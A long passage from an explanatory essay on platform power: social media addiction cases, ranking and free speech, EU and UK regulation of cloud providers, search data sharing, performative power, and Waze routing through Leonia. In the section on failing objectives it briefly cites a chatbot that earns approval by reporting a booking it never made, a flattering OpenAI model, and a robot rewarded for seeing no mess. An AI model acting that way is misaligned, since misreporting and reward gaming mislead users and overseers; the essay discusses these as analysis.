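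A second Los Angeles trial, over claims by two young people, was due to test the same arguments later in the year. Meta settled with both in October, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled on 2 November, a week after jury selection began, and that TikTok and YouTube had already done so. Because of these settlements, no jury weighed the evidence in this case.

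### Is "addiction" the wrong diagnosis?

Mosseri testified in the Los Angeles trial that people can use social media problematically without being clinically addicted. The scientific case for this distinction is good. The DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder but not social media addiction, and researchers disagree about how to define it. The World Health Organization does recognise gaming disorder.

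Survey measures can also make ordinary habits look like symptoms. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, 84 percent of participants often or always showed at least one sign of "moderate addiction", but the signs included checking a phone on waking and using it to relax before sleep. The list for "severe addiction" included feeling annoyed at an interruption. Most participants felt that their phones made their lives better, although 19 percent felt that their phones made their lives worse.

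The economists' definition avoids some of these problems because it relies on what people do when they can restrict themselves. It is still much broader than a clinical diagnosis and could apply to snacks as well as cigarettes. The experiment therefore supports the claim that many people use feeds more than they want to, but it doesn't show that they have a disorder. In court, someone like K.G.M. must prove that a product injured her, not just that she spent too long on it.

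### Is ranking a form of speech?

Technology companies also argue that ranking posts is editorial judgement, which the First Amendment to the US constitution protects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court largely accepted this argument for platforms that select and order posts by their own standards. It left open whether the same protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond solely to users' behaviour.

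Engagement-ranked feeds are hard to place on either side of that line. Showing each person whatever keeps them watching doesn't express an obvious opinion, but the provider still has to decide how much weight to give a comment compared with a like. Facebook publicly defended its 2018 weights as a judgement about which interactions were meaningful.

The argument is more convincing against rules about ranking than against limits on notifications at 2 a.m., which apply whatever the notifications contain. Rules about like counts fall in between. In 2025 a federal appeals court blocked a Californian rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, but left most of the state's restrictions on personalised feeds in place for the time being. Meta has now agreed in a settlement to hide the counts, which a law might not be able to require. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024,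 raises the harder constitutional question because it requires parental consent before a platform gives a minor an algorithmic feed.

### Europe's approach

The European Union regulates addictive design through the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against these platforms, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached it. The Commission objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and suggested effective screen-time breaks, including at night. TikTok rejected the finding and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

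The Commission can act because a company has failed to deal with a risk. It does not have to prove that TikTok injured a particular person, as K.G.M. had to do against Meta and Google. That makes it easier to intervene early, but also to restrict a feature before anyone has established how much harm it does.

The European case also covers adults, whereas Meta's American settlement limits use only for minors. Allcott and colleagues' results are a reason to include adults, but strict limits would restrict the many people who are content with their current use. The economists suggest default limits that users can adjust or turn off. These could help someone who keeps scrolling past bedtime, but would do little for a student who stays on Instagram because all her friends are there.

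## Why do data, computing power and money collect in a few firms?

Two of the best-documented reasons are the fixed cost of computing infrastructure and the difficulty of leaving a provider after building on its services. Data about users also give large firms an advantage, but this advantage shrinks as the data accumulate.

In their 2018 workshop paper, Gürses and colleagues pointed to concentrated data and processing, network effects and the ability to scale, and concluded that a handful of companies could "amass enormous power". This treats size, profit and power as one thing. A firm's size is its share of users, sales or computing capacity, its profit is what it earns beyond its costs, and its power is how far it can change what others do. Uber operated across the world for years before its first annual operating profit, in 2023. Waze is a small part of Google's business, but it could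 fill the streets of Leonia with traffic.

### More users and more data

A search engine learns from clicks which results are useful. If more people use it, it collects more clicks, ranks results better and may attract still more people. The strength of this data feedback loop depends on how much the extra clicks improve the results, and on whether users notice the improvement.

Suppose one search engine gets 100 million clicks a day and a rival gets 5 million, and each needs about 100 clicks on a query's results to rank them well. A query that accounts for one click in 10,000 gives the large engine 10,000 clicks a day and the small one 500, so both have enough within a day. For a query that accounts for one click in 10 million, the large engine needs ten days and the small one 200.

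Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues found in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2022) that a small search engine's algorithm, given enough data, produced results about as good as Google's unpersonalised ones. The small engine's results were worse overall because of less popular searches, for which it had less data. An experiment that varied only the algorithm's data confirmed that data affected the quality of results.

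Beyond some point, more data add little. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) studied search engines that had shortened how long they kept users' logs, and found little evidence that results got worse. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) examined Amazon's sales forecasts. A longer sales history improved the forecast for a product, but each addition helped less. Adding more products mostly did not improve forecasts.

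A search engine with better results also has to attract users. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues ran a field experiment with American desktop users. Making Google users choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. But of those who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, 33 percent wanted to keep it. Many people whose default the researchers had switched to Bing never switched back. Google's lead therefore rests partly on inattention and on mistaken beliefs about its rival. Using Microsoft's search logs, the researchers concluded that giving Bing Google's data on queries and clicks might have little effect on market shares.

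But Bing already had years of data, so that result is only weak evidence about a new search engine with almost none. The evidence is more consistent with a barrier that newcomers must overcome than with an advantage that keeps growing.

### Network effects

A network effect makes a service more valuable to each user as other people join. For example, a student may stay on Instagram because all her friends are there. In an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, about 29 percent of the payment that students needed to give up TikTok depended on other people staying. That share includes both enjoyment of other people's company and fear of missing out.

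Network effects can also connect two groups. In ride-hailing, for example, riders and drivers each wait less when there are more of the other. This favours a large service, but not necessarily a single one. *Dog Eat Dog* (Farronato, Fong and Fradkin, 2020) studied Rover, an American website for finding pet sitters, which bought its rival DogVacay and closed it. Rover's existing users gained from the larger network, but DogVacay's users lost the site they preferred. On average, customers were not substantially better off with one site than with two.

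Network effects are weaker when people can easily use several services at once, as a driver with two ride-hailing apps can. They are often local, so a new ride-hailing firm needs enough drivers in one city, not the whole country. They can also work in reverse once users start to leave, as happened to MySpace when Facebook overtook it in the late 2000s.

### Finding smaller improvements

Halving the error of an experiment takes four times as many users, so a service with 100 times as many users as its rival can detect improvements one tenth as large. It also gains more from each improvement. If a change raises revenue by 0.1 percent, a firm with $10 billion in annual revenue gains $10 million a year, which would pay for a team of engineers, while a firm with $100 million gains $100,000.

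How much this matters depends on where improvements come from. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, showed that large, precise experiments are best if most gains come from ordinary ideas. If most come from rare ideas with very large effects, a firm should test more ideas on fewer people each. Their analysis of Bing's experiments pointed towards the second strategy. A small service can also detect a very large improvement, because it shows up in a small sample, but a large service can still test many more ideas. The arithmetic shows that large firms have an advantage in testing, but not how much of their lead that advantage explains.

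### The fixed cost of computing

A cloud provider has to pay for buildings, networks and servers before it can rent anything out, and it can't recover most of that money if the business fails. Larger providers can spread the cost over more customers. If a network of data centres costs $10 billion a year however much it is used, that comes to $100 per customer with 100 million customers, but $1,000 with 10 million.

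According to the *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30 percent a year since 2020. The CMA gave market shares as ranges. Infrastructure services are raw processing, storage and networking, while platform services are ready-made tools for building and running applications.

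| Provider | Infrastructure services, 2024 | Platform services, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

These shares are evidence of size. On profit, the CMA found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital in cloud services. Its figure of £500 million a year illustrates what customers would overpay if prices were 5 percent above those in a well-functioning market; the CMA did not measure an actual overcharge. Actual prices had risen for some services and fallen for others.

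### Why cloud customers rarely leave

Less than 1 percent of customers switch cloud provider each year. The CMA found technical and commercial barriers that make leaving difficult, though the low rate could also mean that customers are happy.

Managed services are one of the technical barriers to leaving a cloud provider. Suppose an online shop uses a database that only its cloud provider offers, along with that provider's login system. The provider installs, repairs and backs up both, so the shop doesn't have to hire people to do it. But the shop's programs now contain commands that work only on that cloud. To leave, the shop must rewrite and test them, retrain its staff, and probably run the old and new systems side by side for a while. An open-source database on plain rented servers would have been easier to move but more work to maintain, so the lock-in is partly a by-product of the convenience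 customers want.

Providers also charge customers to move data out, which is called an egress fee. At an illustrative price of $0.08 per gigabyte, a company would pay $40,000 to move 500 terabytes elsewhere. A company that uses two clouds and sends 50 terabytes a month between them would pay $48,000 a year. According to the CMA, these fees most affect smaller customers and those that store a lot of data relative to their total spending.

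Committed-spend discounts seem likely to have a similar effect. Suppose a company uses services worth $1.2 million a year at list prices. It promises to pay at least $1 million in return for 10 percent off, so its bill is $1.08 million. A rival then offers to take over work for which the company pays $270,000 after the discount. The remaining services would come to $810,000, but the company would still owe $1 million. Moving the work would therefore save it only $80,000, and the rival would have to charge less than that to make the move worthwhile.

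Yet the CMA found that these agreements, in their current form, do not harm competition, because rivals can profitably compete against them. Growth in a customer's usage probably helps rivals. If the company's usage rose by 30 percent, its bill without the disputed work would be $1.134 million. That is above the minimum, so moving the work would save the full $270,000.

Microsoft's software licences are clearer evidence of power over competitors. AWS and Google have to buy products such as Windows Server from Microsoft to offer them on their own clouds. The CMA found that they can pay Microsoft more for some of these products than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers.

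Metering gives cloud operators a subtler advantage. They charge by the second, the gigabyte or the request, so they have to record how much each customer uses. An operator can add up these records to see which kinds of service are growing across thousands of businesses, including its own competitors. In principle, it could use this information to decide which product to copy next.

There is little evidence that cloud operators use their customers' private data to compete with them. In 2015 AWS began selling a managed version of Elasticsearch, an open-source search tool, and in 2021 the tool's maker, Elastic, changed its licence to stop this. But AWS did not need private data to see that Elasticsearch was popular. Amazon's shop is a closer parallel. In 2022 the European Commission accepted Amazon's promise not to use private data about independent sellers to help its own retail business. The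 CMA did not list a comparable practice among the features that harm competition in the cloud.

### What regulators have done about the cloud

The 2025 investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules on each firm. In March 2026 the CMA's board chose a softer approach. *Actions on cloud and business software* (CMA, 2026) describes changes that the two firms agreed to make for British customers. Both will waive egress fees for at least 180 days when a customer switches, even if it moves only one service. They will also charge lower fees for data that customers send regularly between clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

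The CMA saw no comparable progress on Microsoft's licences and opened an investigation into its business software in May. In October it proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in that field. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

Also in October, the regulator reviewed the cloud changes and concluded that the two firms could do more. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records that in November the regulator began asking developers how they control who may use which service, and about Kubernetes, a tool for running software across many machines. These questions concern the cost of rebuilding an application, which free data transfers do not remove.

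The European Union has gone further with its Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, explains why the Act had not covered any cloud service. The Act's usual test includes having 45 million monthly users in the EU, and cloud firms mostly sell to businesses under contracts that make individual users hard to count. The Commission therefore opened investigations in November 2025 into whether to designate AWS and Microsoft's Azure as gatekeepers anyway.

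On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites their leading position over nearly two decades and the proprietary features that make switching hard. The firms have six months to comply, and fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google.

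The designation may achieve less than it appears to. It requires continuous data portability, but Kirkwood notes that few of the Act's other articles were written with the cloud in mind. A third investigation, into whether the Act suits cloud services, is still open. A separate EU law, the Data Act, bans switching charges from January 2027, but GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) points out that moving an application is a different part of the problem.

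Kirkwood reports that a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November affected government services, health care, schools and policing. The outage is evidence that organisations in many sectors depend on Microsoft's systems, but not that Microsoft can dictate terms to them.

### AI developers and the cloud firms that fund them

Training a leading AI model takes more computing power than most developers could buy, so they rent it from cloud firms, some of which also invest in them. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by FTC staff, examined Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The agreements required the developers to spend much of the money invested in them on their partners' cloud services. They also gave the cloud firms rights such as a share of revenue and, in some cases, access to sensitive technical and business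 information.

If a cloud firm invests $1 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends $800 million of it on that firm's servers, most of the money returns to the cloud firm as sales, and the firm still owns its stake. The arrangement gives a young company computing power it could not otherwise afford. It also makes the investor a supplier, a part-owner and often a competitor, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell their own AI models.

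Larger developers have since spread their computing purchases across more suppliers. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. It kept a stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI, which committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Within days OpenAI also signed a $38 billion contract with AWS. In November 2025 Anthropic, which already used Amazon's and Google's chips, committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. These developers can make suppliers compete for their business, but they still depend on a small group of them.

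Microsoft in turn depends on OpenAI. In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion in contracted future revenue from business customers, about 45 percent of it from OpenAI. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would be left with data centres built for a customer that no longer needed them.

Regulators have changed their view of how AI affects competition in the cloud. In July 2025 the CMA found that AI had "yet to materially alter" it, partly because only a few customers, mainly AI developers, rented the specialised chips. By December 2026 the European Commission judged that large investments in AI were reinforcing the position of AWS and Azure.

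The sums involved would deter most newcomers. In February 2026 Amazon told investors that it expected about $200 billion in capital spending that year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Each figure was more than ten times what all British customers spent on cloud services in 2024.

### What smaller firms gain

The same infrastructure lets small firms do things they could never have done alone. Suppose a start-up needs 1,000 AI chips for a week. Renting them at $3 an hour each would cost about $500,000, while buying them at $30,000 each would cost $30 million, plus the cost of a building and electricity.

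Some prices have fallen very quickly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few suppliers can keep every price high. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. This figure is for a fixed level of ability and doesn't cover the newest models or ordinary storage.

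New companies have also entered the market. OpenAI and Anthropic grew from start-ups into competitors of Google in AI models. CoreWeave, which began by mining cryptocurrency, became a large cloud provider by specialising in AI chips. But 62 percent of its revenue in 2024 came from Microsoft, so at first it was more a supplier to an incumbent than a competitor. New providers of this kind also do little to help the online shop that keeps its orders in a proprietary database. The CMA found that services based on AI chips are not a substitute for ordinary cloud infrastructure.

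The investment could also fail. In the late 1990s telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and several of them, including Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt. Their customers and successors got cheap capacity. Leftover AI chips would be less useful, because they become outdated within years, whereas cable lasts for decades. Heavy spending is therefore evidence of a firm's size and access to money, but not of future profit. A failure might even increase concentration if the only survivors were firms with other profitable businesses.

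### Measuring a platform's power over its users

Market shares are a poor guide to power when a service is free and nobody agrees what market it is in. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed measuring power directly, as how much a platform can change its participants' behaviour by changing its algorithm:

$$P = \sup_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(z_f(u),\, z(u)\big)\big]$$

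Here *n* is the number of participants, *f* is a change the firm could make, and *d* is the distance between two records of a person's behaviour. *z*(*u*) is the record of what person *u* does now, and *z_f*(*u*) is the record of what they would do after change *f*. The formula averages the distance between these two records over all participants, then takes the change with the largest average.

Suppose a video service moves cookery videos up for half of its viewers and down for the other half. The first half watch ten more minutes of cookery a day and the second half ten fewer. Total viewing stays the same, but the service's performative power over cookery viewing is at least ten minutes, because the formula counts the size of each change, whether up or down. Some other change might have a larger effect, so any single experiment gives a lower limit. An investigator can run one without knowing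 the firm's objective.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm with little performative power can gain little by steering people, so it may as well learn from them as they are. In their model, a monopoly can make participants spend up to the full value of the service on adapting to its algorithm. For example, a video maker who earns $1,000 from a platform would spend up to $1,000 on meeting its requirements. Personalisation increases a firm's performative power, but competition between two perfectly interchangeable services can reduce it to zero. Few real services are that interchangeable, so two competitors will often not be enough to eliminate it.

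Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured the power of search engines in *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024). Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, as an update to the ranking might, and the researchers analysed tens of thousands of clicks. On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by around 40 percent. A shop that used to get 300 visits from the top position would get about 180, although nothing about the shop had changed.

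In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own price-comparison service above those of rivals, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest using performative power to measure the effect of something a firm has already done, such as this, as well as to find out what it could do.

A high figure does not prove harm. For example, a navigation app that warns of a collapsed bridge changes nearly every driver's route, and the drivers are glad of it. The answer also depends on which behaviour an investigator measures. A provider can have great power over which shop people visit but, as the experiments on feeds and covert chatbots suggest, very little over their political opinions.

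### Making Google share its search data

In August 2024 an American federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. His order of September 2025 requires Google to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some data on how users interact with its results, but not its advertising data. Mehta banned exclusive contracts, though not payments for default placement, and refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to pause the data sharing during the appeal. The government and a group of states filed their own appeal in February.

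The experiments on search give some idea of what the order could achieve. Allcott and colleagues expected Bing, which is already large, to make only limited gains in market share from Google's data. A new search engine would have more to gain, mostly on rare queries. Those queries are also the most sensitive, because a search for an unusual illness in a small town can identify the person who typed it.

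The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share data on searches and clicks with rival search engines, after anonymising personal data. One rival, DuckDuckGo, complained that Google's anonymisation method left out about 99 percent of queries, including the rare ones that a small competitor most needs.

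## Are the harms mistakes in the objective, or the result of what the firm wants?

The harms can be mistakes in the objective or results of what the firm wants. Some start as oversights and persist because correcting them would leave the provider worse off. The question matters most for people who never use the service. They can't quit it, and their discomfort doesn't lower any of its metrics, so a provider can harm them without losing engagement or revenue.

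### Waze and Leonia

Leonia is a 1.6-square-mile town about two and a half miles from the George Washington Bridge into New York, and commuters had cut through it for years. The mayor, Judah Zeigler, said about 4,000 cars used to enter the town in the morning and evening rush hours, but with navigation apps the number rose to 12,000 when there was a delay at the bridge (BTPM, *New Jersey Town Restricts Streets From Commuters To Stop Waze Traffic Nightmare*, 2018). One resident said she sometimes needed 10 to 15 minutes to get out of her driveway.

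Zeigler said that the apps could leave out the town's side streets only if access to them was restricted. In January 2018 Leonia therefore closed 60 of them at busy times to drivers who didn't live or have business in the town. By May it had not fined anybody, yet Zeigler reported that traffic had returned to the main roads. If he was right, much of the change probably happened because the apps stopped sending drivers down the closed streets. Waze applauded the town's effort and pointed out that congestion existed before navigation apps.

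Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who commuted through Leonia, sued the town, complaining that the closure pushed traffic into neighbouring towns. The state's transport department joined the case. On 30 August 2018 a judge declared the closure void because it affected a state road and the town had never obtained the state's approval. CBS News reported that Leonia had to take down its signs, and News 12 New Jersey reported that the town had to tell the apps its streets were open (*Judge rules Leonia's local road restriction is invalid*).

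In *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, the judge refused in October to reconsider and saw "no tangible harm" to residents beyond the chance of sitting in more traffic (Bariso, 2018). This view treats residents only as drivers and leaves out noise and the safety of children walking to school. But Leonia had not claimed any specific harm in its request, so the judge had little else to consider.

Leonia tried again with rules for about 55 streets, and the state rejected those too. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey ordered a proper review in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020). The state rejected the rules again, and the court upheld that decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022).

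The 2022 ruling included a finding, based on the state's traffic counts, that drivers leaving the highways to cut through to the bridge did not explain Leonia's rush-hour traffic. The town was still relying on a report from 1998, long before phones had navigation apps. The mayor's figure and the state's counts could both be right if the surge came only on days with trouble at the bridge. The court did not count cars itself, and it defers heavily to state agencies. Still, the evidence that Waze caused most of Leonia's traffic is weaker than the town's fame suggests. Los Angeles had a similar disagreement. In WGBH's *The Road Less Traveled* (2016), a spokesman for the city's transport department, which received data from Waze, would not blame any single cause for the rise in cut-through traffic.

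### A hundred drivers and a short cut

An app could cause such a problem while giving every driver good advice. For example, suppose 100 drivers have to get past a town each morning. The highway always takes 20 minutes. Each car on the town road adds 12 seconds to the trip for everyone on it, so the trip takes 2 minutes with ten cars and 20 minutes with 100.

If only ten of 100 drivers know the short cut through town, they take 2 minutes each and the other 90 take 20 on the highway, for a total of 1,820 minutes. Suppose everybody then gets an app that recommends the quickest route. The town road is quicker than the highway until all 100 cars are on it, so the app sends everybody there. Each driver then takes 20 minutes and the total is 2,000, the same as if the short cut did not exist. The best split for drivers is 50 on each road, which takes a total of 1,500 minutes.

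The app misses this split because it counts the time a driver saves by switching roads but not the delay to other drivers. With 50 cars already on the town road, the next driver saves 9.8 minutes by leaving the highway but delays each of the 50 by 0.2 minutes, or 10 minutes in all.

Researchers call the ratio between the two totals, here 2,000 to 1,500, the "price of anarchy". *Online Traffic Routing* (2021) notes that they have studied it extensively using two-road networks like this one, which are named after the economist Arthur Pigou.

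None of these totals includes the residents. Suppose each car through town takes a combined 10 minutes from them, in waiting, lost sleep and so on.

| Cars through town | Drivers' minutes | Residents' minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 1,820 | 100 | 1,920 |
| 25 | 1,625 | 250 | 1,875 |
| 50 | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The best number of cars is now 25. The split that was ideal for drivers is no better overall than closing the road, and any traffic makes the residents worse off.

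### What routing apps do to whole cities

In 2018 nobody had shown that apps make traffic worse across a whole road network. Alexandre Bayen, a researcher at Berkeley, called it "an open problem" (Route Fifty, 2018). *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) had reported something like the example in a model of the I-210 freeway in Pasadena, California. In the model, travel times on the freeway and the nearby city roads became equal once about 17 percent of drivers used an app, so the short cuts no longer saved time.

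The best later simulation, *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024), had more mixed results. It modelled the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, using routes from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox, and raised the share of drivers who followed an app from zero to 100 percent. When all drivers followed an app, they used up to 14 percent fewer stretches of road than when none did.

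In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions usually fell when a moderate share of drivers used a navigation app, but the benefit often shrank as more drivers did so. In Rome, emissions with Bing Maps ended up 9 percent higher than with no app. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom still cut emissions by 19 to 22 percent when everyone used them.

These apps mostly moved traffic onto main roads, the opposite of what Leonia complained about. In Florence, the share of emissions on highways and other large roads rose from 18 to 36 percent, so the people harmed by the faster trips were those living beside these roads. But the simulation can't rule out the Leonia effect. It left out Waze, which offered no public access to its routes, and it used the other apps' routes for typical traffic. An app that reacts to a sudden jam at a bridge might route drivers quite differently.

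Google has since tested a remedy on real roads in ten American cities over six months (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026, *The power of collaboration*). The engineers picked about 100 congested stretches of road in each city. On alternate days, Google Maps steered drivers away from them if another route took a similar time on similar kinds of road. The change affected fewer than 2 percent of trips. Speeds rose by about 2 percent on the chosen stretches and by about 0.35 percent on all the roads affected, including those that received the extra cars.

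These gains are small, but drivers who didn't use Google Maps shared them, and the drivers it diverted lost little time. The experiment measured speed and fuel, not noise or safety. In Atlanta it moved cars from a central highway to many roads around the edge of the city, where residents might not see the result as an improvement.

### Seven ways for an objective to fail

In their 2018 workshop paper, Gürses, Overdorf and Balsa listed seven ways an objective function can be inadequate. Most of the examples here come from cases already described.

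| What is wrong with the objective | Example |
|---|---|
| It aims at a harmful outcome | Software that looks for the lowest pay each driver will accept |
| It has harmful side effects | Commuter traffic on residential streets |
| It benefits only some users | Pokémon Go, with more to find in cities than in the countryside |
| It puts the risks of experiments on users and their surroundings | A navigation app that tries out an unfamiliar road at night |
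| It fails in a setting it was not built for | Speech recognition that works for men's voices but not for women's |
| The system can reach the target without the intended result | A chatbot that earns approval by reporting a booking it never made |
| It distributes errors unfairly | A model that is 96 percent accurate overall but often wrong about a minority |

The list gives engineers useful questions, but it sorts failures by what happens and mostly leaves out why. A provider might overlook the traffic on residential streets, or might know about it and not care. Only the first failure on the list implies a purpose, and "inadequate" is an odd word for it, since an objective that keeps wages low may be adequate for the company.

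### Why good intentions may not be enough

The 2020 version of the longer *POTs* paper addresses the question of why with a small model. Let θ be the system's settings. *U*(θ) is the provider's utility, meaning what it gains from those settings, and *B*(θ) is their true benefit to society, including people who don't use the service. The provider can't observe *B* directly, so even a well-meaning one has to work with an estimate, *B̂*(θ). The loss to society is

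$$\Delta B = B(\theta^{*}) - B(\theta^{\circ})$$

where θ* stands for the settings that would result if the true benefit counted, and θ° for those the provider actually chooses.

In the example, θ is the number of cars sent through town, and *B* is the negative of the total time lost. If a single provider guides all 100 drivers, its loss depends on what it includes.

| What the provider does | Cars through town | Total minutes | Loss ΔB |
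|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each driver the quickest route | 100 | 3,000 | 1,125 |
| Minimises all drivers' time but ignores residents | 50 | 2,000 | 125 |
| Includes residents, but puts their cost at 4 minutes a car | 40 | 1,920 | 45 |
| Includes residents at the true cost | 25 | 1,875 | 0 |

The second and third providers mean well but have a poor estimate of *B*. Overdorf and colleagues expect the loss to be larger when the provider has no incentive to care than when it lacks knowledge. This example fits that pattern, though other numbers could reverse it.

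They also argue that a provider with goodwill and full information may still fail. Accounting for the peculiarities of every street would be expensive, and other apps also send cars through town. Suppose a rival guides 50 of the 100 drivers and sends them all through town. The well-informed provider can keep its own 50 on the highway, but the loss is still 125 minutes. Its users also spend 20 minutes on a trip that takes the rival's users 10. If they notice and switch, all 100 cars will go through town.

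The simulation of Italian cities supports part of this argument. One TomTom service weighs fuel use as well as time, a seemingly better objective, but emissions from its routes followed much the same pattern as those from the other services. Cornacchia and colleagues conclude that improving each trip separately does not necessarily improve the overall result, because many drivers are sent onto the same "green" roads.

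The model's weakest point is *B*, the true benefit, which it treats as a fact that a provider could in principle discover. Drivers and residents would disagree about how many minutes of commuting a quiet street is worth. A town council or a court has some authority to settle that question. If Waze settled it, the company would be making public policy, even if its estimate were excellent.

### Accident or incentive?

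*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, is about accidents, which it defines as cases where designers had one objective in mind but the system they built produced harmful and unexpected results. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or close its eyes because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. Four of the seven failures appear in the paper as types of accident: side effects, risky exploration, unfamiliar settings and reaching the target without the intended result.

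In their position paper on fairness, Overdorf and colleagues object that this way of thinking assumes a provider would correct its system if it had the right tools. It leaves out the possibility that the provider chose the harmful objective deliberately. Their example is Uber, which they say matches drivers and riders to maximise profit while minimising drivers' wages. If they are right, the system is designed to keep pay low, and better engineering would presumably lower it further.

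The objection is good, but a little unfair to the 2016 paper, which covered only accidents and listed misuse, fairness and policy as separate subjects. The paper's definition also supports the critics' case, because it requires an accident to be unexpected. The first jam in Leonia may well have surprised Waze, but a jam after the town had complained could not have. A later jam was therefore not an accident under that definition, even if nobody at Waze wanted traffic in Leonia. It was a side effect of the short trips that the company wanted for its users and achieved.

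How much fairness methods can achieve depends on which side of this dispute is right. A fairness constraint is a rule, added to an objective, that limits how differently the system may treat groups. Suppose a pay algorithm gives one group of drivers £14 an hour and an equally large group £10. A constraint that requires equal pay is satisfied if both groups get £12. The second group gains, but the company's wage bill stays the same, and if £12 is too little to live on, all the drivers are underpaid. Overdorf and colleagues make the same point about subprime loans, where a constraint could ensure only that a lender distributes bad loans fairly.

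They are right that constraining the distribution leaves the aim unquestioned. But sometimes the distribution is the harm, as with job ads that reach mostly men, and then a constraint addresses it directly. Spreading a harm can also make it smaller. If the 100 drivers had two identical towns to cross, sending 50 through each would cut the drivers' total time from 2,000 minutes to 1,000, though the residents of the two towns would still lose 1,000 minutes between them.

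### How to tell error from intent

A provider rarely wants the harm itself, so the practical question is whether it knew about the harm and kept the settings that caused it. The best evidence is a dated record of what staff knew and what they did next.

OpenAI's flattering model looks like an error, because the company began withdrawing it within days of its release. Facebook's 2018 formula looks like an error that became a choice. Zuckerberg was still protecting its metric in 2020, more than a year after researchers had reported that the formula rewarded anger. Outsiders know this about Facebook only from leaked documents.

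What a company would have to give up to correct a harm can also help show whether the harm was a mistake. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* describes two French towns. The mayor of Rungis, near Paris, called a volunteer who edits Waze's map, and together they found that its street categories did not reflect a new bypass. Correcting this plain error required almost nothing of Waze, although some residents still saw no change six months later. In Tremuson, apps send lorries through the centre when the expressway slows down, and the mayor's office tried to contact some of the companies without success. A correction there would make some drivers' trips longer. A company's silence is weak evidence of intent, since it may only mean that nobody reads the messages, but it does suggest that the company had little reason to answer.

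Outsiders can also check whom the errors favour. Honest mistakes should sometimes cost the provider money. If ten independent mistakes were each equally likely to help or hurt it, the chance that all ten would help would be 1 in 1,024. A lawsuit that Overdorf and colleagues cite accused Facebook of overstating video viewing times by as much as 900 percent, an error that would have made its ads look more valuable. That figure is an allegation, and a single error can't show whether Facebook's mistakes usually favour it.

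Even a clear pattern of errors that profit the company would not prove that it planned them. A company quickly notices errors that lose it money but may never notice errors that make it money. After a few years, most of the remaining errors would be profitable, even though nobody chose them. The company would still be responsible for looking only at its own losses.

Google now has evidence from its own experiment that it can reduce congestion by changing fewer than 2 percent of trips. According to Arora and Kreidieh, none of the leading navigation products optimised routes for the whole system as of July 2026. If that is still true in a few years, ignorance won't be a good explanation, although competition from other apps might be.

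### What each diagnosis means for remedies

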